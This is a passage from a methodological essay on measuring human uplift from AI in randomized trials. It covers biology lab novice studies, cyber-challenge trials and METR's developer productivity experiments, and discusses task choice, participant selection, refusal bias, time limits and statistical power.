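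Written tests can also understate uplift. A person working in a laboratory can show a model a photograph of a failed attempt and ask what happened, but someone writing a plan hasn't attempted anything yet. If AI is mostly useful for solving problems as they arise, only a trial in which participants carry out the task will detect that benefit.

Carrying out a task also takes manual skill, which *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* identifies as often the main barrier for untrained people, ahead of knowledge. In that pilot, Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory carried out a harmless multi-step procedure, and researchers confirmed the product with an instrument. The cost of such work limits researchers to a few tasks and a few people. A trial can also understate uplift if it ends before participants have had time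 to turn good advice into a finished product.

AISI reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work, so this does not show that using AI more would help a given person. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of AI use and success at growing cells, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

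### A prescribed route or a free choice

A task can usually be done in more than one way, so researchers can either prescribe a method or let participants choose their own. Prescribing a method makes the arms easier to compare and lets researchers see where participants get stuck. But choosing a method may be what novices need help with, and a trial that supplies one gives the control arm some of the help that AI would have provided.

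Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped on every benchmark except the longest virology task, where people with AI scored 53 percent on average, compared with 58 percent for people without it. Everyone who attempted this task received the research paper that described the central method. The researchers suspect that this turned a search for the right method into a reading exercise, which may explain the lack of benefit. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

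When participants choose their own methods, the result also reflects how well they search for one. But they spread out over many methods, and some fail because they picked a bad one that they would have abandoned with more time. The rules of a trial also exclude some methods. Hong and colleagues let participants choose their own methods for each task, but fixed the tasks and prevented people in both arms from asking anyone for help, even on a public forum. Outside a trial, a novice without AI could ask an experienced person. If AI mainly replaces that person's advice, banning such help makes AI look more useful than it is.

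To see why finding no effect on one route does not clear the others, suppose that the short-sellers in the earlier example have three ways to find a mistake in a company's accounts:

| Route | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the formulas in its spreadsheets | 20% | 20% |
| Comparing ten years of its published reports | 5% | 35% |
| Interviewing former employees | 10% | 10% |

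A trial that told everyone to check formulas would correctly find that AI has no effect on that task. But AI would still raise the chance of success from 20 to 35 percent for a short-seller who takes the most promising route. A person free to choose needs only one good route, so evidence that AI does not help them has to cover every route that AI could plausibly make better than the current best one. Uplift on a poor route, however, may not matter. If AI raised the success rate for comparing reports only to 15 percent, checking formulas would still be the better choice.

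The example assumes that people know which route is best. If they don't, AI could help by pointing them to it, even if it didn't make any route easier. A trial that tests each route separately would miss this benefit.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes two routes in biology that do not involve a novice consulting a chatbot. In one, AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, do some of the biological design work themselves. In the other, experts use agents to test far more designs than they could before. The laboratory trial covers neither, because its participants were novices and its tasks gave them no reason to design anything new. If researchers list the plausible routes before a trial and mark which ones they tested, readers are much less likely to mistake a result about one route for a result about all of them.

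### Proxy tasks

Active Site asked participants to make a virus that cannot reproduce on its own, as a proxy for dangerous work. This virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The researchers simplified some tasks and supplied the DNA for producing the virus, so participants who failed to assemble DNA could still attempt this task. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The share who completed the core sequence of tasks, 5 to 7 percent, is therefore probably higher than the share of similar people who could manage a real project in the same time.

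It is much harder to say whether a proxy overstates or understates the effect of AI, because making a task harder can raise or lower the measured effect. When the task was handling small volumes of liquid, 78 percent of people succeeded without AI. That left AI little room to help, and a harder task might reveal a larger effect. But if a task is too hard, everyone fails. Both arms scored zero on one of Zhang and colleagues' three programming tasks, so we can't tell from that task how much AI would help with a slightly easier version.

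Proxies also tend to be well documented. People in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Someone attempting an obscure or sensitive task may find no videos, which would lower the baseline success rate and could make AI more valuable. But models may also be less helpful with tasks that little has been published about.

Because of its safeguards, a model may help with a harmless proxy task but refuse the dangerous version. The proxy would then overstate uplift for people who have only the public model. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off, so their result is closer to how much the models could help a novice without those classifiers.

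For most ordinary jobs, researchers can study people's real work instead of a proxy task. They then don't have to generalize from the proxy to the work itself, but real assignments vary in difficulty from person to person, which makes the comparison noisier and scoring harder. A company studying its own staff may accept noisier results for a more direct answer. A government studying attacks has to use a proxy, and ideally several with different flaws. If AI helps with both an easy, well-documented proxy and a hard, obscure one, neither task's peculiarities are likely to explain the whole effect.

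### Final success or milestones

People who read a trial usually care most about whether participants completed the task. But final success at a hard task is rare, and Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed its main result. Participants reach milestones along the way more often, which makes differences between groups easier to detect. Hong and colleagues recorded both milestones and final success for four of their tasks.

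| Task | Milestone with AI | Milestone without AI | Final success with AI | Final success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 75% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 29% | 24% | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 13% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 18% | 9% | 10% | 7% |

In the DNA assembly task, more people reached the milestone with AI than without it, but slightly fewer finished. Of the 22 people with AI who reached the milestone, 12 finished, compared with 14 of the 18 without AI. AI may have been less useful for the last part of the work, or it may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone when they would otherwise have stopped earlier. The numbers are too small to choose between these explanations or to rule out chance. Either way, a reader who saw only the milestone results would have expected more people to finish with AI.

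In the virus production task, more participants with AI succeeded than reached the milestone. The milestone measured an intermediate result, and participants could evidently meet the final standard without it, which makes it a poor guide to progress. The researchers had also lowered the final standard to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied participants with only small amounts of starting material. They made this change before they learned who was in which arm.

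A milestone can also include people who have already gone wrong. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the correct materials for assembling DNA, and 12 of them finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate from that point on was 41 percent (12/29), not 21 percent (12/56). Using the lower figure could greatly overstate how much the novices' lack of manual skill held them back.

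Counting many small steps can overstate the evidence, because the steps are not independent. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps and found that 21 of the steps were completed by more people in the AI arm than in the arm without AI. But anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. Some of the early steps also required little ability, such as starting the task or requesting any materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for DNA materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones at a similar rate to people without it. The researchers' model of progress through the steps, which estimates a single effect for each task, gives probabilities of 81 to 96 percent that AI helped. This is moderately strong evidence that AI helps novices get further through a task, and weaker evidence that it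 helps more of them finish.

Milestones are most useful when everyone who succeeds has to pass them and when reaching them takes some of the skill needed to finish the task. Researchers can check both conditions in a pilot by following a few competent people through the whole task. Setting the milestones and the final standard before the trial starts prevents researchers from choosing whichever measure turns out to favour AI.

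Partial credit can also show whether an effect on written answers is due to strict marking. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions required people to pick out every correct statement from a list, with no marks for getting most of them right. The researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. Answers from people with AI needed fewer changes, so the effect was not just a result of strict marking.

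### Picking tasks by hand or sampling them

Researchers usually pick tasks by hand. This lets them focus on the steps that experts consider hardest or most dangerous, but it also lets them favour tasks that are easy to run or that they expect AI to do well on. Whether the results apply to a wider class of work depends on how well the chosen tasks represent it.

Hong and colleagues make such a claim when they estimate a ratio of 1.4 for a "typical" task. Their model treats the five tasks as a sample from a larger collection of similar ones, but the researchers chose them to represent one particular process. Five tasks also give little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks. The upper limit of 2.62 reasonably summarizes the trial's results, but it is a much less reliable limit on how much AI could help with a sixth task.

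The alternative is to choose tasks from a defined list by a stated rule. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot based on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which sorts general work activities into four categories. From each category, the researchers took the activity that appears in the most occupations: monitoring processes, drafting technical specifications, planning work, and interpreting information for others. They wrote one task for each activity and randomly assigned the tasks and access to AI among 500 people recruited online.

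On average, people with AI scored 25 percent higher and earned 61 percent more points per minute. The separate tasks gave very different results:

| Task | Effect of AI on quality | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes | 22% higher | No significant change |
| Drafting specifications | 23% higher | No significant change |
| Planning work | No significant change | No significant change |
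| Interpreting information | No significant change | 42% less |

A study that used only the planning task would have found no effect of AI on office work, and one that scored only quality would have missed the gain in interpreting information, which matters to an employer who pays by the hour. AISI suggests that AI helped less with planning because the task called for open-ended judgement. Scoring may also have contributed, since inconsistent marks can hide a real difference. The AI graders that marked the answers agreed less closely with human graders on planning (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the other tasks (at least 0.82).

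AISI's rule is easy to check, and it prevents researchers from choosing activities because AI is good at them. But it selects the most widespread activities rather than a random sample, and these may not resemble the rest of the list. The researchers also wrote the tasks to require no specialist knowledge, which excludes much of what professionals are paid for. Each activity also covers a wide range of work but is represented by a single invented task. Monitoring, for example, includes both a nurse watching a patient and an engineer watching a gauge.

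Recruiting more people does not reduce the error that comes from using few tasks. Suppose researchers draw tasks at random from a long list, and the true effect of AI varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With four tasks, the average effect has a standard error of 12/√4 = 6 points from the choice of tasks alone, even if thousands of people do each one. With 36 tasks, the standard error falls to 12/√36 = 2 points. The written benchmarks have the advantage of containing many questions, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general.

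Randomly sampling tasks suits an employer who wants to know the average effect across a job. It is less suitable for a government worried about a project that most people abandon at one or two difficult steps, because the sample could miss those steps. Researchers can instead ask experts to list the steps where people usually fail, publish as much of the list as is safe, and sample from it. The result then depends on the quality of the list, which other experts can inspect and dispute before the trial begins.

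## Choosing participants

A task that stops a beginner may be routine for a specialist, so researchers have to choose tasks and participants together. They need to know each participant's expertise in the task's field, skill with AI (the AI literacy introduced earlier) and willingness to take part. Willingness depends on the conditions of the trial, including the chance of having to work without AI.

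Participants can have subject expertise without skill in using AI, or the reverse. A retired virologist may never have opened a chatbot, while a student who failed biology may use one regularly. Expertise affects how often people succeed without AI, and therefore how much AI can improve their results. Skill with AI affects how much of a model's ability they can apply to the task. Willingness to take part does not change how much AI helps any one person, but it determines which people and tasks the researchers observe.

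### Subject expertise

The usual reason to expect novices to gain most from AI is that they have the most room to improve, and a model can explain the terms and first steps that an expert learned years ago. Large workplace trials support this expectation. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced developers. But even the less experienced developers were working programmers, so the result is weak evidence about people who have never written a program.

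Experts might gain more from AI than novices because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a trial of a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio, held during preparations for the Los Alamos pilot. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Someone who knew the machine would have ignored the advice, but a novice might have looked for the button. Subtler errors are worse because nothing as obvious as a missing button alerts the novice.

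Direct evidence that experts gain more than novices on the same task is harder to find. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found that those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. This is evidence that skill with AI matters, not that subject expertise does, and the gains were the workers' own estimates. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

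Both arguments can be right about different tasks. Suppose a novice has 2 points of ability, an expert has 6, and AI adds 3 points for everyone. A person completes a task if their total is at least as high as its difficulty.

| Difficulty of the task | Novice without AI (2) | Novice with AI (5) | Expert without AI (6) | Expert with AI (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
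| 8 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| 10 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only novices gain on the easiest task, only experts gain on the middle one, and nobody gains on the hardest, even though AI gives everyone the same help on all three. A trial with a single task therefore cannot settle whether AI helps novices or experts more, even if it recruits plenty of both.

### Lower-skilled attackers and laboratory novices

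A RAND trial tentatively supports this picture. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it to find out how much AI helps would-be cyberattackers who are less skilled than expert security researchers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half worked without AI, and the other half had access to AI tools, with models including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to more technical people, and set three chains of challenges, each representing a complete operation.

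On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimates of AI's effect on completing a chain were statistically insignificant, and Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices gain more.

That caution seems right. Even with only two tiers of equal size, each arm of each tier would have held about 39 people. With success rates between 30 and 65 percent, the 13-point gap between the two gains would have had a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 points. A trial of this size could easily have shown technical participants ahead by chance.

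Novices gained the most from AI on the opening questions of each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. More determined people may not benefit from the added motivation, because they would have reached the second question anyway.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither figure was statistically significant. Both figures include only people who finished, and those who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it, despite random assignment. For instance, if AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

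Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times. The results therefore partly reflect how people responded to refusals, which is part of skill with AI and may differ between tiers. Technical people probably also know more about AI on average. To separate the effects of technical skill and skill with AI, the researchers would have needed enough novices who were good with AI and enough technical people who weren't.

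The Los Alamos pilot was far smaller, with ten participants. Five were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. Three of the five with AI completed the three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have at least three of those four successes by chance about a quarter of the time.

After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but its own counts (one at the first attempt and one more at the second) add up to two. In a group of five, that discrepancy of one person is 20 percentage points. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably brought both groups closer to success. The volunteers were novices at bench work, but they worked at a national laboratory and had completed its safety training. Novices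 without either advantage might have done worse in both groups, and ten people are too few to show what would have happened to the gap between the groups.

### METR's first experiment with experienced developers

METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code is public and open to outside contributions, for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found them through professional networks and by approaching active contributors to large projects, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code.

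Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, so a fast developer could not make one condition look better just by being assigned to it. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, and the tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

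The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the researchers adjusted for this because the AI tasks happened to be ones the developers had forecast to take slightly longer even without AI.

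Expertise seems to explain part of the slowdown. AI slowed the developers more on kinds of tasks they knew well and on tasks for which they needed little reference material. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate. One developer who was new to a tool estimated AI had saved him three hours, while another thought an AI agent could never beat him in the specialised part of the code he maintained.

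The developers caught the model's errors, as those who favor recruiting experts would expect. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the code that Cursor generated, and all of them reported having to modify AI-written code. But the trial measured how long tasks took, and checking the code added to that time. The projects also had strict reviewers, so developers couldn't save time by submitting mediocre code. A less careful programmer might have accepted the model's first answer and appeared to gain more from AI.

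Skill with AI is a popular alternative explanation. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44 percent had used Cursor. The researchers found no meaningful difference between those who had and those who hadn't, and no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. AI appeared to speed up work by about 25 percent beyond 50 hours, but only one developer had that much experience. After the paper appeared, a second developer told the researchers he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks brought the estimated speedup beyond 50 hours to roughly zero. These results leave open whether long practice helps, and they are a good reason to distrust any subgroup result that depends on one or two people and their memory of how long they have used a tool.

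The confidence interval is also easy to misread because it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing these 16 developers. Nearly all of its precision comes from the number of tasks. METR did not draw its developers at random, but even a random sample of 16 would have a standard error of 20/√16 = 5 percentage points from the choice of people alone if the true effect varied between developers with a standard deviation of 20 points. This would hold no matter how many tasks each person did.

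One reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what repeated trials might find if effects differed between populations as much as they do in medicine and economics. With the same AI, the results could range from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. This range depends heavily on the assumption that effects vary as much as in those fields, which may not hold for programming. Still, it is a better guide than the original interval for a different group of programmers. Becker and colleagues themselves warn against applying the slowdown to most developers, and say large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code are compatible with their results.

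### Refusing to work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that METR began in August 2025. Its 57 participants included ten developers from the first study and 47 new recruits from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, with AI again allowed or disallowed at random for each task.

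| Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first experiment | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of these in the second | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new ones in the second | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The intervals for the original developers barely overlap, so something probably changed between the experiments. It could have been the models, the developers' skill in using them, or which developers and tasks remained. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

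METR's main reason is that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. More of them turned down the study because they would have had to do half of their work without it. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Both kinds of refusal remove the cases in which people expect AI to help most. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by declining. From interviews and surveys, METR concludes that rising expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but both changed at once and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

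After random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest of these, the easier ones remain in the data and working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

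Refusals can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. A firm has 100 programmers, and every task takes ten hours without AI. Half of each person's tasks suit AI. Forty of the programmers are enthusiasts who have become good at using AI.

| Time saved with AI | Tasks that suit AI | Other tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 enthusiasts | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| 60 others | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Suppose a firm has 40 AI enthusiasts, who save 45 percent of their time by using AI, and 60 other employees, who save 10 percent. The average saving is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 10 = 24 percent. Researchers invite everyone to a trial, but 30 of the enthusiasts refuse to give up AI for half of their work. The remaining ten enthusiasts and 60 others save an average of (10 × 45 + 60 × 10)/70 = 15 percent. If the ten enthusiasts then hold back every task that suits AI, leaving only tasks on which they save 10 percent,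 the measured saving falls to 10 percent. This is less than half of the true figure, even though the researchers assigned tasks at random and everybody reported their hours honestly.

Splitting the results by group is even more misleading. Enthusiasts and others both save 10 percent in the trial, so enthusiasm appears to make no difference, although across the firm it is associated with a difference of 35 percentage points. Reweighting the groups to match the firm, using the formula given earlier, also produces 10 percent, because the tasks that would have shown the difference are missing from the data.

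It is less certain that refusals hid so much in METR's case. People decide whether to refuse based on how much they expect AI to help them, and the developers in the first experiment expected AI to save them time when it was slowing them down. If expectations were unrelated to real gains, losing the optimists would not bias the result. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) checked this with METR's published data. AI cut the time by about 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5 percent on other tasks. Expectations therefore seem to predict real gains to some extent.

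TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimated saving from 6 percent to about 20 percent. This calculation is deliberately generous. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger contrast, and METR believes that refusals affected only a minority of developers and tasks. TFD also gives no margins of error. But the people who refused may have gained more than anyone who stayed, in which case even 20 percent would be too low.

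It is also unclear whether the missing tasks should count in full. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish between uplift on the tasks people would do without AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and uplift in the value of what they produce. A researcher with AI might spend one hour building an interactive chart that would otherwise take twenty. But without AI she would never have spent twenty hours on the chart, and it may be worth little more to her than an hour of ordinary work. If developers held back many tasks like this one, METR's estimate understates how much faster they do their current work, but it may be closer to the increase in the value of that work, which should matter more to an employer deciding what to pay for AI.

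METR's most recent experiment with people avoids the refusal problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not hold back the tasks on which AI helps most.

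This design measures only the gain from one model over another, not the gain from AI over no AI. Researchers could in principle link the two. If an earlier trial had found that similar people worked 1.2 times as fast on the same task with the older model as with no AI, they would work about 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.2 times as fast with the newer model as with no AI. This only works if the people and the task match. The earlier trial would also have to take place while enough people are still willing to work without AI, and METR expects such trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

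### A procedure for recruitment and reporting

Researchers should measure participants' skill in the subject and with chatbots before assigning anyone to an arm. A short practical test in the subject is better than a job title, and a short chatbot exercise on an unrelated topic is better than asking how many hours people have used one. Self-reported hours can be unreliable, as with the developer who forgot more than 100 hours of using Cursor. Everyone should take both tests, so that any practice they provide is the same in each arm. Whether to train participants further is a separate decision.

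The next step is to recruit people across the full range of both subject expertise and skill with AI. Convenience recruitment, which Paskov and colleagues found in most of the trials they discussed with practitioners, tends to bring in many people of one kind. A simple plan has four groups: novices with low AI skill, novices with high AI skill, experts with low AI skill, and experts with high AI skill. Researchers then randomly assign people within each group to the two arms, so that every group is split evenly.

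Small groups make the estimates from such a trial imprecise. With 200 participants, each of the four groups has 25 people in each arm. If 30 percent succeed without AI and 50 percent with it, the margin of error around the 20-point gain in one group is about 27 points either way. Combining the two groups of novices reduces it to about 19 points. Researchers who can recruit only 200 people may do better to choose one contrast in advance, such as novices against experts, and treat other comparisons as exploratory.

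Recording refusals takes little effort. Researchers can ask everyone who declines about their experience, how they use AI, why they declined and what payment would have changed their mind. They can also randomly vary the pay they offer each invitee. If AI has a larger effect among people recruited at $150 an hour than among those recruited at $50, the lower rate probably kept out people who gain more from AI. That comparison needs a large sample, but even a small trial can report how many people refused at each rate.

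If participants choose their own tasks, they should first list everything they plan to do in the coming weeks, forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then mark the tasks they will not submit. Researchers can compare the forecasts for submitted and withheld tasks to see whether people are holding back the ones on which they expect AI to help most. They should also count the tasks that people accepted but did not finish, separately for each arm. METR is considering setting fixed tasks, running shorter and more intensive trials, and paying more. It has also considered assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but developers who dislike doing half of their work without AI would dislike doing all of it that way even more.

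The report should give the effect in each group and the difference between groups, each with a confidence interval. A significant effect among novices and a non-significant one among experts do not establish that novices gain more. It also helps to use outcomes that other researchers have used. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. When studies share so few measures, it is hard to tell whether two trials disagree because one recruited experts or because they measured different things.

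Finally, researchers can calculate how much the people who declined could change the result. In the invented firm, suppose that nobody held back tasks, so the 70 participants saved 15 percent of their time on average. If the 30 who refused could plausibly have lost 20 percent or saved as much as 60 percent, the average saving for the whole firm lies between 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 20 = 4.5 percent and 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 28.5 percent, a range that includes the true figure of 24 percent. A firm that would buy the tool only for a saving of at least 20 percent should not reject it based on the participants' 15 percent. It would learn more by persuading a few of the refusers to take part than by recruiting another 70 people like the current participants.

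## Setting time limits and numbers of attempts

A trial's success rate measures success within a given period. Hong and colleagues report that 55 percent of novices without AI grew cells within about 53 days. On day 45, about half of that arm had not yet done so. The measured effect of the same AI on the same people can be large, small or zero, depending on when the researchers stop counting successes.

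### How extra attempts change the effect

If each attempt at a task has a 5 percent chance of success without AI and a 10 percent chance with it, the chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ without AI and 1 − 0.9ⁿ with it.

| Attempts allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.00 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 41.0% | 18 points | 1.81 |
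| 13 | 48.7% | 74.6% | 26 points | 1.53 |
| 40 | 87.1% | 98.5% | 11 points | 1.13 |

AI doubles the chance of success on every attempt, but the ratio of overall success rates with and without AI falls steadily as people get more attempts. The difference between those rates grows until the thirteenth attempt and then shrinks, because the people without AI catch up. A team that allowed five attempts and a team that allowed forty would therefore correctly report very different effects.

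The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance. Suppose instead that only 40 percent of people can do the task at all without AI, with a 12.5 percent chance on each attempt, and that AI raises this share to 80 percent. The success rates on the first attempt are still 5 and 10 percent. After five attempts they are 19.5 and 39 percent, which a trial of ordinary size could not distinguish from the second row of the table. After forty attempts they are about 40 and 80 percent, and the ratio is still 2. If everyone has the same chance, AI speeds up people who would have succeeded anyway, so it matters little to someone with plenty of time. If AI instead raises the share of people who can do the task, some people succeed who otherwise never would. Only a long trial can show which case holds, so it is risky to extrapolate from a short one.

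### When AI pays off late

A short trial can also miss an effect that grows. Suppose people without AI have a 3 percent chance of finishing a project each week. People with AI have a 2 percent chance in each of the first four weeks, because learning to use it slows them down, and a 10 percent chance each week after that.

| Length of trial | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
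| 4 weeks | 11.5% | 7.8% | 0.68 |
| 8 weeks | 21.6% | 39.5% | 1.83 |
| 12 weeks | 30.6% | 60.3% | 1.97 |

A four-week trial would suggest that AI is harmful, and the twelve-week trial would find that it nearly doubles the success rate.

There is little evidence for such a delayed benefit. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI thought it less helpful in week eight than they had in week two, while the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. The experienced developers in METR's study showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with a new tool. But both periods are short compared with the years people have spent learning to use search engines.

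Long trials are also harder to interpret because the AI changes while they run. Hong and colleagues gave participants each new model as it came out. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived 15 days before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before it ended. If results with AI had suddenly improved in the last two weeks, nobody could have told whether practice or the new models were responsible.

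### Ceilings and completion times

In Active Site's liquid-handling task, 78 percent of people passed without AI, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1/0.78 = 1.28 no matter how good the AI was. The final pass rate with AI was 82 percent, which looks like almost no effect.

The results look different when measured by speed. Participants who passed needed a median of five attempts with AI and eight without it. Half of the AI arm had passed after about two days, and half of the control arm after about three. This resembles the bottom row of the first table, where unlimited retries let the slower group catch up. However, the evidence is not strong, because only one of the researchers' two tests of completion time found a significant difference on this task.

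The clearest gain in time was in growing cells. Up to a cut-off at 53 days, participants with AI spent an average of 33.3 days without having succeeded, compared with 39.3 days for those without AI, a difference of about six days (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 11 days). People who never finished count as having taken the whole period, so the difference reflects both more people finishing and people finishing sooner. Suppose that in a 50-day trial everyone who finishes takes exactly 30 days, and that 60 percent finish with AI and 40 percent without. The averages are 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 days with AI and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42 days without. AI seems to save four days, although nobody who finished was any faster.

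Saving time on one task can also improve the chance of success on another. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who grew the cells sooner had longer for the harder task. Some tasks also started later than others. The researchers released the task of measuring genetic material in session 23 of 39, which left about three weeks for it. The low success rates on that task might have been much higher over the full eight weeks, so they are a poor guide to how hard it is compared with the others.

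### Floors and statistical power

A floor is the opposite problem, in which so few people succeed in either arm that success rates barely show the benefit of even a useful AI. The core sequence of three tasks hit a floor because the planners had expected novices to do far better.

| Task | Expected without AI | Observed without AI | Expected with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
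| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners were nearly right about how many people would grow cells without help, but badly wrong about the other two tasks. They also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA and least with growing cells, the reverse of what happened. Subject experts and experienced forecasters outside the study were also too optimistic, predicting that 12 percent of participants would complete the whole sequence without AI and 27 percent with it.

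These errors matter because the number of participants depended on the forecast. Power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. At the expected rates, about 75 people in each arm gave the trial 90 percent power. At the control arm's actual rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent, so the trial would probably have missed a near-doubling of the success rate. By the planners' method, 90 percent power for an effect of that size would have required roughly 440 people in each arm, almost six times as many as they had.

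Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13, or 17 percent, for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test. If AI had really doubled the odds of success, any significant result would have overestimated the effect.

### What an inconclusive result allows

An inconclusive result can still rule out some effect sizes. For the core sequence, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, so access to mid-2025 models probably raised the share of these novices who finished within eight weeks by no more than about 7 points. The trial is good evidence against the increase of almost 22 points that the planners had expected.

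The trial does not justify concluding that the models did not help. Its data exclude the effect the planners expected in percentage points, but its wide interval for the risk ratio includes the ratio they expected, 40.4/18.8 = 2.1. Hong and colleagues' statement that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures is therefore well supported in percentage points but poorly supported as a ratio.

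The conclusion should also state how long participants had. The trial doesn't show who would have finished in month four, and someone willing to persist that long is the kind of person a government worries about.

### Estimates of time saved

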